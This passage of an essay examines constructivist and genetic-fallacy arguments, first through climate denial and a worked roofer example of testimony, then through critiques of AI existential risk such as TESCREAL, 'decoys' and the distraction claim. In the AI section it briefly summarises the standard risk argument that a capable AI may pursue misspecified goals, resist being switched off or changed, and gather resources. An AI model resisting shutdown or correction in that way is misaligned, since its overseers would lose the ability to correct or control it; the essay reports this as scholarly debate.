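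The evidence that climate deniers adopted constructivist arguments is thin. Hansson himself found only a few connections between constructivism and corporate denial, and could not tell how far they went. He names no climate denier who drew on Latour. Luntz would very probably have written the same memo if Latour had never published anything.

A different complaint has more support. De Camargo argues that constructivists studied scientists who were trying to find things out, however biased, and so had no good way to deal with people who were trying to prevent others from finding out. Neutrality is a sensible method for studying a dispute between two honest laboratories, but if one party is a public relations firm hired to create the appearance of a scientific dispute, neutrality helps it do so.

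The missing evidence might still turn up. Historians know about Berger's work for the tobacco industry largely because the industry's private papers became public. The legal settlement with the American states required the cigarette companies to release documents, and *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* credits this release with most of what people now know about the industry's inner workings. Researchers have seen far less of the coal and oil companies' files. If those files ever become as open, researchers should check them for similar work by sociologists.

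## When a claim's social origin bears on its truth

If those files did show that sociologists had written arguments for the oil companies, readers would know whom to blame, but they would still have to work out whether the arguments were any good. Four arguments, illustrated below with global warming, are easy to confuse here because each begins with how people came to hold a belief or whom it suits.

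| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed, so unreal | People constructed global warming. What people construct isn't real. | Global warming isn't real. |
| Constructed, so it could have been otherwise | People arrived at the finding through choices and events that might have gone differently. | People might have arrived at a different finding. |
| Promoted by interested parties, so unreliable | The people who assert it gain when others believe them. Such people would often say the same thing whether or not it was true. | Their word is poor evidence. |
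| Useful to the powerful, so false | The belief serves powerful people. Beliefs that serve powerful people are false. | The belief is false. |

### An idea and the thing it is about

Anyone who argues that global warming is unreal because it is socially constructed needs to say what people constructed. In *The Social Construction of What?*, the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking (1999) collected titles of books on the social construction of subjects from authorship to Zulu nationalism. Most of the titles name things, but he found that many of the books were about ideas. One book on women refugees in Canada, for example, was about the classification "woman refugee", which lawyers, officials, social workers and the women themselves had shaped. A book revealing that social upheaval drives women from their homes would have been pointless, because everybody knows that.

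Global warming is also both an idea and a thing. The idea includes an average temperature for the whole planet, which researchers calculate from thousands of separate records using methods they had to choose. The thing is the extra heat in the air and the oceans. The argument's first premise is true of the idea, but its conclusion is about the heat. Evanoff makes the same objection to some environmental philosophers in *Reconciling Realism and Constructivism*. He says that people's understanding of nature varies with history and culture, but that this doesn't support equating that understanding with nature itself.

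The second premise is also wrong, because people can construct real things. Hacking's example is rent. Rent wouldn't exist without people and their institutions, but a tenant who owes $850 on the first of the month can't get out of paying by pointing that out. The argument does work against someone who claims that a human arrangement is a fact of nature, but it refutes only that claim, and the arrangement still exists.

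Ideas about people can also change the people they describe. A woman who needs refugee status to stay in Canada learns which characteristics officials look for, and may come to see herself differently. Hacking calls such classifications interactive. Carbon dioxide absorbs the same amount of heat whatever anyone calls it, though people who believe it warms the planet may decide to emit less.

Anyone who refuses to separate the idea from the thing has to answer Hans Radder's argument about the ozone layer, which Hansson quoted. If the ozone hole were the same thing as the talk about it, it would disappear as soon as everyone stopped talking. That is absurd, so the hole and the talk must be different things. The dates also support this conclusion. British researchers announced the hole in 1985, but records from their Antarctic station showed ozone had been thinning there each spring since the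 1970s, before anyone was talking about a hole.

Few constructivists seem to hold the view that Radder attacked. In *Being Constructive*, Burningham and Cooper (1999) answer fellow sociologists who said that constructivism amounts to denying environmental problems. They argue that this "extreme" constructivism bears little resemblance to the mild approach in most empirical studies, and misdescribes even the radical kind. In their view, a constructivist can either refrain from moral and political claims and study how other people make them, or take an openly environmentalist position. Neither requires denying that the problem exists. Fischer likewise insists that constructivism doesn't mean "that there is no physical world".

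Hacking also had trouble finding extreme constructivists. He notes that the philosopher John Searle argued vehemently against the view that everything is socially constructed, but named no one who held it. Hansson later found several scholars who had doubted global warming, so the defence doesn't cover everyone. But Buttel, the most prominent of them, relied mainly on a different argument, that people with a stake in the belief had pushed it beyond the evidence.

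### What could have been otherwise

The philosopher Paul Boghossian (2001), in *What is social construction?*, thinks the core of calling a thing socially constructed is saying that it could not have existed unless people had built it, and that they need not have built it. Hacking adds that people bother to say this only about things that seem inevitable. A book called *The Social Construction of the Federal Reserve* would be silly, since everyone knows that people set up the American central bank. Many constructivists also say that the thing is bad and that people would be better off without it, but these further claims need reasons of their own.

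Saying that a scientific finding could have been otherwise can mean that researchers might have believed something else, or that they might have believed something else and been right. The history of TRF supports only the first, weaker claim. If the American funding agency had withdrawn its money in 1969, researchers might have gone without the structure of TRF for years, or settled on a wrong one. It doesn't follow that a competent laboratory could have found a different structure that worked. Hacking, in *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, asks whether any successful investigation of the same subject would have to reach the same results, if those results are correct. He makes a case for each answer and deliberately leaves the question open. Even if the answer is no, other researchers might simply have asked different questions, which is no reason to think the actual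 results are wrong.

The geographer David Demeritt has applied these distinctions to climate science. He begins with Sokal, who had invited anyone who thought the laws of physics were mere conventions to try breaking them from his twenty-first-floor window. Demeritt (2006), in *Science studies, climate change and the prospects for constructivist critique*, replies that Sokal had lumped together four different uses of "construction":

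- People construct social conventions, such as those of gender.
- They construct institutions, such as physics as a separate discipline.
- They construct knowledge, including the standards by which they call certain beliefs about gravity "laws".
- According to idealists, they construct reality, so that gravity works because people believe in it.

A fall from the window would refute only the idealists.

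Demeritt's main example is the "hockey stick", a graph that the climatologist Michael Mann and colleagues published in the late 1990s. It shows average temperatures in the northern hemisphere staying fairly level for most of the past thousand years and then rising steeply. Thermometers did not exist for most of that period, so the researchers reconstructed the temperatures from tree rings, ice cores, corals and sediments. They had to convert each of these into a temperature, combine records from scattered places, and calibrate the result against modern instruments, making judgements at every step that others could contest.

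A constructivist can show where those judgements came in, but somebody has to redo the work to find out whether they were good. Stephen McIntyre, a former mining engineer, and the economist Ross McKitrick charged in 2005 that Mann's statistical method tended to produce hockey sticks even from random numbers. That is a serious kind of objection, because a method that gives the same shape whatever happened to the climate provides no evidence about it. Other researchers could check the objection, and in 2006 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences largely vindicated the graph. Even if the graph had failed, the physics of how gases absorb heat, the models and the evidence from earlier climates would have remained. Demeritt complains that the climate sceptics systematically ignored these.

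Demeritt thinks constructivists have more to offer on how researchers and governments frame the problem. The usual approach counts a tonne of greenhouse gas the same wherever it comes from. Critics in developing countries objected that this equates the "luxury" emissions of rich countries' cars and power stations with the "survival" emissions of poor farmers. Their objection could be right without any change to the temperature record. Demeritt also criticises Robert May, who as president of the Royal Society called in 2005 for a "scientifically-determined" limit on greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. Scientists can estimate what each level would do, but how much harm is too much depends on what people value.

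According to Demeritt, politicians who justify a policy in purely scientific terms leave its opponents with only the science to attack. The US government's climate research programme spent more than $16 billion in its first ten years but did little to bring the parties together. Fischer similarly regards many disputes about climate facts as stand-ins for political disputes, which fact-checking alone can't settle.

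Demeritt says his aim is "not to denounce climate science because its framing is socially contingent". He still wants to condemn the sceptics for breaking scientific norms such as honesty and open discussion, but he no longer bases those norms strictly on their power to guarantee truth, and values them as much for political reasons. He concedes more than he needs to, because although open criticism can't guarantee that a graph is right, researchers who publish their methods and answer objections are more likely to find their mistakes.

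### The word of an interested party

Logic textbooks warn against the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by where it came from. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2021) gives an example from the tobacco industry. German scientists were among the first to link smoking to cancer, and Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public places. When Western governments later considered similar bans, the industry was quick to point out the Nazi precedent. This was a bad argument because overwhelming evidence, independent of anyone's politics, shows that smoking is harmful.

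But Boudry thinks origins often do matter. If a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and he then turns out to have persecutory delusions, most people will reasonably stop worrying about the phone. The friend's belief came from what the philosopher Guy Kahane calls an "off-track" process, one that doesn't respond to the truth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, also finds the idea of a genetic fallacy odd at first. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, he points out that people who can't analyse a chess position themselves trust a move by the computer Deep Blue because they know what kind of program produced it.

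Boudry concludes that the concept of the fallacy is at fault. The distinction between testimony and argument in Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* preserves what is useful in that concept. We have little reason to believe a claim on a liar's word, but we can still judge a liar's argument by examining its premises and logic.

Suppose a homeowner thinks, based on the house's age, that there is a 30% chance the roof needs replacing. A roofer inspects it and says it does. The homeowner assumes this roofer would condemn 80% of bad roofs and 20% of sound ones, which makes the roofer four times as likely to condemn a bad roof as a sound one. Out of 1,000 such roofs, the roofer would condemn 240 of the 300 bad ones and 140 of the 700 sound ones, or 380 in total. The chance that this condemned roof is bad is therefore 240/380, or about 63%.

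Then a neighbour reveals that the roofer earns a commission on every new roof and condemns every old one, good or bad. Of 1,000 roofs the roofer condemns, 300 are bad, so the chance that this roof is bad goes back to 0.3. It doesn't fall to 0, because the roofer would have said the same about a bad roof.

Next the homeowner climbs into the attic and finds a damp beam, which is five times more likely if the roof is bad than if it is sound. In general, evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

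| What the homeowner goes by | Odds that the roof is bad | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The age of the house | 3 to 7 | 0.30 |
| Age, and the word of a roofer who seems honest (ratio 4) | 12 to 7 | 0.63 |
| Age, and the word of a roofer who condemns every roof (ratio 1) | 3 to 7 | 0.30 |
| Age, that roofer's word, and the damp beam (ratios 1 and 5) | 15 to 7 | 0.68 |

The neighbour's pedigree argument completely cancelled the roofer's testimony but did not affect the evidence from the damp beam. If the roofer had been honest and had not based the verdict on the same beam, the two pieces of evidence together would have given odds of 60 to 7, or a probability of about 0.90. The neighbour's news therefore lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.68, and the homeowner should still probably replace the roof.

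To lower the probability that the roof is bad below 0.3 on the strength of the roofer's word, the neighbour would have to show that the roofer is wrong more often than right. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, calls such a source "anti-reliable" and distinguishes it from an unreliable one. A magic eight-ball, which answers yes-or-no questions at random, is unreliable but still right half the time. A roofer four times likelier to condemn a sound roof than a bad one would be anti-reliable, and that roofer's verdict would lower the probability to about 0.10. Klement thinks such sources are rare, though he allows for teenagers determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe.

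Most pedigree arguments don't fully succeed either. The commission gives the roofer a reason to exaggerate, but a roofer who condemns too many sound roofs may lose customers. If the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, the probability is about 0.39, a little above where it started. People who point to the donors behind warnings about AI, or to the profits behind reassurances, likewise give a reason for distrust but don't show how much distrust is warranted.

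The homeowner must also check that the other evidence is independent of the roofer. If the beam appears only in the roofer's photograph, the photograph is partly testimony too, and the roofer may have left out twenty pictures of dry beams. The starting figure of 30% would have the same problem if it came from the roofer's leaflet. A pedigree argument against the leaflet would then be a reason to work out a new starting figure, which could be higher or lower.

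### When testimony is all there is

Most people who want to know about the climate can't check the evidence themselves. They rely on others to read satellite data and drill ice cores, and a successful pedigree argument would leave many of them with nearly nothing to go on. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two supposed experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each presents, whether other experts agree, how qualified people rate the two, their interests and biases, and their past record. In the climate dispute, people could allege interests on both sides, so a novice who considered only interests would have little basis for choosing.

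Novices can't judge most of what experts say to each other, but Goldman thinks they can sometimes judge how well each expert answers the other. If one has a reply to every point and the other keeps failing to answer, the first probably knows more. He warns that a quick and fluent speaker may just be well coached. A record of successful predictions is harder to fake, at least once the predicted events have had time to happen.

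Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they didn't simply copy one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Counting the followers adds nothing, just as a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it. If a second roofer, as reliable as the honest one and working independently, also condemns the roof, the odds rise to 48 to 7, a probability of about 0.87. If the second roofer only read the first one's report and signed it, the probability stays at 0.63. A critic who shows that a thousand believers all got their belief from one source has therefore shown that their number adds no evidence beyond that source, but not that the source was wrong.

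### Useful to the powerful

Serving the powerful doesn't make a belief false. The finding that smoking causes cancer suited Hitler, who detested smoking, and it was true. Inferring that a belief is false because it serves the powerful would work only if such beliefs were false more often than true. But powerful people usually have some use for the truth. A general needs accurate maps, and a government that wants to tax people needs to know how many there are.

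Karl Mannheim, one of the founders of the sociology of knowledge, distinguished refuting an idea from what his translator called "unmasking" it. People who unmask an idea, he wrote in 1925, leave aside whether it is true and show what function it serves, hoping to loosen its hold on others. Hacking illustrates the difference with a businesswoman in Toronto who wouldn't let couriers into her fourth-floor office because there were too many serial killers about. A friend could refute her by saying that serial killers don't invade offices like hers. The friend could instead unmask the idea by saying that the category of the serial killer serves certain interests and that somebody has conned her into an irrational fear, but that wouldn't show whether it is safe to open the door.

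Two books by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie show that the same kind of history can leave a body of knowledge intact or help to discredit it. In *Statistics in Britain* (1981), he describes how Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and others developed statistical methods that served the interests of their class, with eugenics as a leading concern. As Hacking observes, no reader concludes that MacKenzie has refuted the correlation coefficient, and statisticians of every political opinion still use it.

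In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), MacKenzie studied the guidance of nuclear missiles. The weapons makers had to persuade taxpayers that American missiles were very accurate for the money, and that enemy missiles were accurate enough to justify buying more. They used incompatible measures of accuracy for the two purposes. Hacking thinks the book refutes the claim that anyone had correctly defined missile accuracy. MacKenzie did this by examining the measures, though the weapons makers' interests helped to explain why the measures were so odd.

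An idea's usefulness to the powerful can still weaken a common argument in its favour, that so many people wouldn't believe it unless there were some truth in it. Klement shows that a critic can answer this argument, without committing a fallacy, by offering a better explanation of the belief. At a séance, for example, the participants may feel sure that a spirit is moving the cup, because none of them is pushing it on purpose. Boudry explains that they are pushing it, with tiny muscle movements they don't notice. That removes the reason for believing in the spirit, though it doesn't prove that there are no spirits. Similarly, if a government rewards people for professing a belief, the number who profess it is poor evidence that it is true. If the government also punishes those who publish objections, the lack of published objections is poor evidence too.

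### How symmetry turns into a verdict

Symmetry, the rule that true and false beliefs need the same kinds of explanation, does not include any of these four arguments. In his original statement of the strong programme, Bloor even says that causes other than social ones will "cooperate in bringing about belief", as Iseda notes in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*. A historian who follows the rule can explain Galileo's belief that the moon has mountains partly by what he saw through his telescope, as long as the historian also asks what Galileo's opponents had seen and read.

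A sociological explanation of a belief can mislead when it leaves out the evidence. Suppose a sociologist properly declines to say whether the planet is warming, but also omits the temperature records, perhaps because mentioning them would seem to favour one side. She can then explain the belief only by careers, grants and political hopes. She will find plenty of these, since any belief that millions of people hold is bound to suit some of them. Her explanation will look complete, and readers may well conclude that people would have believed in the warming whether or not it was happening.

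That amounts to setting the likelihood ratio to 1, as the neighbour did with the roofer. But the neighbour knew that the roofer condemned every roof, whereas the sociologist has only left out anything that might have shown a difference. If she then says that the belief goes beyond the data, as Buttel and his colleagues did, she is judging the belief with a method that was meant to avoid such judgments.

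In *Realism, Relativism, and Constructivism*, the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto recommends a "Weak Programme" in which sociologists explain scientists' preferences first by the evidence and the standards their community accepts, and only then, in some cases, by social factors. This would prevent the mistake, but it could create another if sociologists stopped looking for social factors once they had found some evidence. Schally, for example, had evidence that TRF contained three amino acids but set it aside because he trusted Guillemin's suggestion, so a historian needs both the measurement and the trust to explain what he did.

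A sociologist can also test whether interests are enough to explain a belief by looking for a time when the belief changed and the interests didn't. Throughout the 1960s, Guillemin's group wanted to be the first to identify TRF. In 1966 they began to doubt that it was a simple peptide, and in 1969 they went back to the three amino acids, each time because of new laboratory results. Ambition can't explain why they changed their minds twice, though it may explain why they worked so hard on the problem for so long.

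## What constructivist critics say about AI risk

Most scholars who describe AI risk as a social construction study how people came to take it seriously, or argue that people take it seriously in the wrong way. Few say that the danger is unreal. They had much to write about after the spring of 2023. That March, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems in an open letter. In May, leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

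Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, summarise the usual argument behind such warnings. People can't specify exactly what they want a system to do, so a very capable system may pursue something slightly different. Whatever its goal, it is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and gains resources, so it will tend to resist anyone who tries to switch it off or change it. If AI systems also help to design better ones, they may soon be able to plan better than the people in charge of them.

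Critics who think nobody could build such a system will call the danger unreal. Those who think it possible but much less likely than the warnings suggest will call it overstated, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell did in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. Others say the danger is badly framed, because people imagine a contest between humans and machines when the trouble lies with, say, the companies. A critic may also say only that the worry is contingent, meaning that people might have come to worry about something else. Neither of these last two criticisms requires a view on how likely the danger is.

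### Who gets to say what AI will do

Vassilis Galanos, who studies expectations and expertise in AI, gives a mostly contingent account. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos 2019) examines how prestigious intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs began to warn publicly that AI was an existential threat after its revival post-2010. They had expertise of some kind, but Galanos doubts that they knew much about AI. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos singles out Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who influenced discussions of AI policy between 2014 and 2018 despite having little or no experience of programming AI.

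The talk applies the social construction of technology, a method for studying what different groups see in the same machine and how one view wins. The standard example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. Athletic young men thought it exciting, while women and older men thought it unsafe, and the argument ended when manufacturers settled on lower wheels. Riders really did go over the handlebars, so a scholar can use this method without doubting that a machine is dangerous.

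In AI, the groups range from "singularitarians", who expect superhuman machines, to "job-displacementarians", who expect unemployment. Researchers who worked on symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules, remembered the "AI winters" when funders lost patience with the field, and often criticised talk of existential risk. Researchers on neural networks, which learn from data, once avoided the name "AI" because it raised unrealistic hopes. They returned to the name when their methods began to succeed. Galanos says Geoffrey Hinton, the most famous of them, played a large part in this change, both as a scientist and as a commentator on existential risk.

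The point about expertise was stronger in 2018 than it is now. Hawking had no experience in AI, but Hinton helped to invent the methods in question, and he signed the extinction statement and left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. His authority doesn't settle the matter, because Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, disagrees with him so completely that, as Swoboda and colleagues observe, at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Galanos can explain why journalists call Hinton, but judging whether Hinton is right requires looking at his reasons.

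### TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, in the first place. Their answer is a group of overlapping ideologies that they call TESCREAL. Ozy Brennan defines its parts in a critical reply, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*:

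| Ideology | What its followers believe or try to do |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and create or become new kinds of minds |
| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
| Rationalism | A community founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to reason better |
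| Effective altruism | A community that uses evidence and reason to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

Gebru and Torres (2024) trace the movement building AGI back to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They argue that many eugenicist attitudes, such as racism and contempt for disabled people, are still widespread in the movement. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the builders talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid being held accountable. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, adds Torres's observation that effective altruists and the people who want to speed AI up have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

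They mainly object to how the danger is framed. They recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of a "presumably all-knowing" system. This seems to imply that AGI would be unsafe because nobody can write a full set of tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything, which is a simpler reason than Yudkowsky's. Torres has also written that technology is far more likely to cause human extinction than to save people from it, so Torres must think existential risk is real.

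Tracing an idea to eugenics does not show that the idea is wrong. Galton and Pearson developed their statistics partly for eugenics, but the correlation coefficient still works. Gebru and Torres have a better case when they say that the attitudes behind eugenics affect systems in use today, because researchers can test those systems for discrimination. But even if researchers found discrimination in every system, that would not show whether people could keep control of a much more capable one.

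Brennan thinks the label is useful for one thing, which is showing outsiders what Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen have in common. This is easy to miss, because Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI is letting sick children die. But both assume that human minds are nothing special, that AI is among the most important technologies for the future, and that the descendants of humanity should spread across the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would mostly notice that they all believed in voting.

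But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as though they held all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Globaia, in a guide to the TESCREAL paper, notes that not everyone linked to the ideologies accepts every view in them and that the paper's claim concerns the ideas driving the race to AGI. That answers Brennan's objection as it applies to the paper, but Brennan was mostly criticising what Torres had written alone.

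Torres also accuses longtermists of being willing to sacrifice living people to imaginary future ones. Brennan replies that anyone who worries about the climate already cares about people who don't exist yet. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause extinction at one in a thousand, which ought to make a longtermist consider banning aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for this because they think other dangers are greater. Brennan concludes that the "real disagreement" is factual. Whether someone worries more about AI or the climate depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within thirty years.

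That is right, and it is the best point in the exchange, but Brennan drops it. By the end of the article, Brennan claims that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like, and that Torres's critique comes from "a complete rejection of technological progress". Torres did call for slowing or halting innovation, and Brennan reasonably asks what would then happen to premature babies on ventilators. But telling readers to distrust the critique because its author dislikes technology is another pedigree argument.

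### Three manifestos and 81 papers

Other critics focus more on how people write about the risk than on who believes in it. In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev compared a text from each of three camps. They looked for "sociotechnical imaginaries", a term from Sheila Jasanoff, the scholar who had turned down the asbestos and dioxin companies, for shared pictures of a desirable future that a society expects science and technology to bring about.

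The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe people out. It wants governments to agree to halt AI development or control it strictly, and to build an "off switch". In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen expects growth without limit and treats regulators as the enemy. DAIR wants technology that serves marginalised communities, and wants people to be free to refuse harmful systems even when engineers could build them.

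Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that every camp presents the future as already decided, which leaves governments with only extreme choices. They describe critical scholars as supporters of regulation who helped to shape the European Union's AI Act, but also as fatalists, some of whom regard reform as futile. Their own summaries don't support that conclusion very well. They say that DAIR sees AI as something people can reshape or reject, and MIRI's request for an off switch suggests it thinks someone could use one. Because they examine only one text for each camp, they also can't tell whether a habit is shared across the camp or specific to one organisation. They claim that the risk is badly framed, but their comparison can't show whether MIRI is right about superintelligence, since they treat MIRI's views and DAIR's hopes alike as imaginaries.

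Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) come closer to calling the risk overstated. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals for articles about AI and existential risk, and found 233. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant articles, 81 were left, and at least two of the three researchers read each one. They wanted to know how the articles defined AI, how they dealt with time and probability, and what they said about the conditions a dangerous AI would need.

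The reviewers objected that many articles measured AI by its victories over people in games and tests. Many also brought in consciousness or sentience, often without evidence that a machine could have either. Calculations were very common, and the reviewers thought they gave guesses "an aura of perceived objectivity". One philosopher argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Almost none of the articles discussed the chips, data centres, investment or politics on which any future AI depends. David Thorstad, one of the exceptions, argued that physical limits and the falling productivity of research would stop machines from improving themselves at an accelerating rate.

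The neglect of chips and money is a serious fault, because people who control the supply of chips might be able to stop a dangerous project. But Bareis and colleagues also say that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise. Their evidence doesn't support that, and they had already said that nobody can prove or disprove such futures. Even if many people give poor reasons for believing in a risk, someone still has to check whether it is real.

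They also made an odd choice in searching peer-reviewed journals. They acknowledge that much of this debate happens elsewhere and that their sample doesn't cover every scientific view. AI researchers publish many of their experiments as preprints and conference papers, and AI systems have changed enormously since September 2024. The introduction makes a stranger mistake when it lists Andreessen among those whose ties to Vice President JD Vance moved "the AI X-risk agenda" to the centre of American policy. Andreessen has spent years attacking that agenda.

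### Decoys

Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, think that even most critics of AI are looking at the wrong thing. (Janet Vertesi is a sociologist at Princeton, and danah boyd, who spells her name without capitals, studies technology at Cornell.) They call the wrong things decoys. Investors and companies are rearranging money, labour, data centres and political influence for their own benefit, and meanwhile everyone else argues about:

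- what AI really is
- when its inevitable future will arrive
- which jobs it will disrupt
- whether it is safe
- how governments should regulate it

Some decoys are deliberate, but others come from well-meaning people who believe they are holding the industry to account. Safety is a good decoy because it means fair and reliable products to one audience and preventing extinction to another, so a company can reassure both while it continues to build. Talk of extinction also makes AI companies look like the only people qualified to prevent it. Regulation became a decoy in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI developers. Established companies often benefit from rules they have helped to write, as railway owners once did.

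Vertesi and colleagues draw on Latour's actor-network theory, and at their best they trace particular connections, as he recommended. For example, cloud computing companies invest in AI developers who then depend on them for computing power, and anyone can check this by following the money. But their theory also resembles the critique that Latour warned against, because it is hard to think of anything a company could do that would count against it. They interpret opposition to regulation as companies protecting their power, and requests for regulation as a trap. They also say that scholars who expose biased algorithms contribute to the "Project of AI", as do those who invite affected communities to help design them.

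They don't call extinction impossible. They write that "whether or not AGI appears", people will have to live with the power and infrastructure that this race leaves behind. So they are claiming that the risk is badly framed, but that claim depends on an assumption about the size of the risk. If there were a substantial chance of extinction, people working to prevent it would not be attending to a decoy, even if Altman found their work convenient.

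### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

The most popular of these criticisms is that warnings about extinction distract from the harm AI already does. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editors preferred to discuss "actual risks". In using that phrase they assumed their conclusion, because a risk can be actual now even though any harm would come later.

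In April 2026, AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, published a stronger version by its head of journalism. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the tobacco companies' strategy of calling for more research. Technology companies still use this strategy for some products. In a recent trial over addictive design, experts from Meta and YouTube said the evidence against their products was too weak. But Kayser-Bril argues that for AI, the companies have done the reverse and advertised a possible catastrophe, which even the nuclear industry never tried.

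Kayser-Bril relies mostly on timing. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In March 2023, while politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes, Musk and other executives called for a pause that none of them then observed. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

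The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could also explain the timing more simply, since it startled executives, scientists and politicians at about the same time. Executives who believed their own warning might still have refused to stop while their competitors carried on. Kayser-Bril has nothing comparable to the company memos that historians of tobacco can cite. He sensibly doubts there was a secret meeting, and thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

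It is less clear that the story worked. The AI Act that passed in 2024 still had rules for AI in hiring, lending and policing. In November 2025, the Commission formally proposed delaying many of them, arguing mainly for simpler rules and European competitiveness. Kayser-Bril also says that Musk successfully used the same trick in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system, to stop a high-speed railway in California. But the state began building the railway in 2015.

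Industry executives also disagree about whether to focus on extinction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, both complained that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from more immediate problems. Since some executives make the distraction argument too, critics can't assume that the extinction argument is the one that serves the industry. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety had helped draft out of concern about catastrophic risks. The bill would have required safety testing and made developers liable for some disasters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies.

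### Testing the distraction claim

Swoboda and colleagues analyse the claim by writing it out as an argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, leads companies to steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract people from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

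Investment in generative AI, for instance, rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, according to an industry index published in 2024. But ChatGPT is a more obvious cause of that rise than fear of extinction, and some of the money could pay for work on present problems. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes around the time he vetoed SB 1047, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Google searches about AI ethics held steady or grew, and AI ethics organisations continued to find funders.

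Some of their other evidence is weaker. They mention that Google took its image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, but this shows only that a company will deal with a present problem once it becomes a public embarrassment. They also excuse the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit for emphasising existential risk by comparing it to climate summits that say little about habitat loss, but this might not reassure an environmentalist who works on habitat loss. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check the paper's examples but doesn't refute them.

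They concede that there could be "some" distraction. A developer worried about bias might focus on cleaning its training data, which may do nothing to help control a more advanced system. So the two concerns can compete for the same engineers, though usually not for the public's sympathy.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) set out to measure the public's sympathy. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They assigned participants to read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, or to read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the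 headlines differed in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

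| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
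| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

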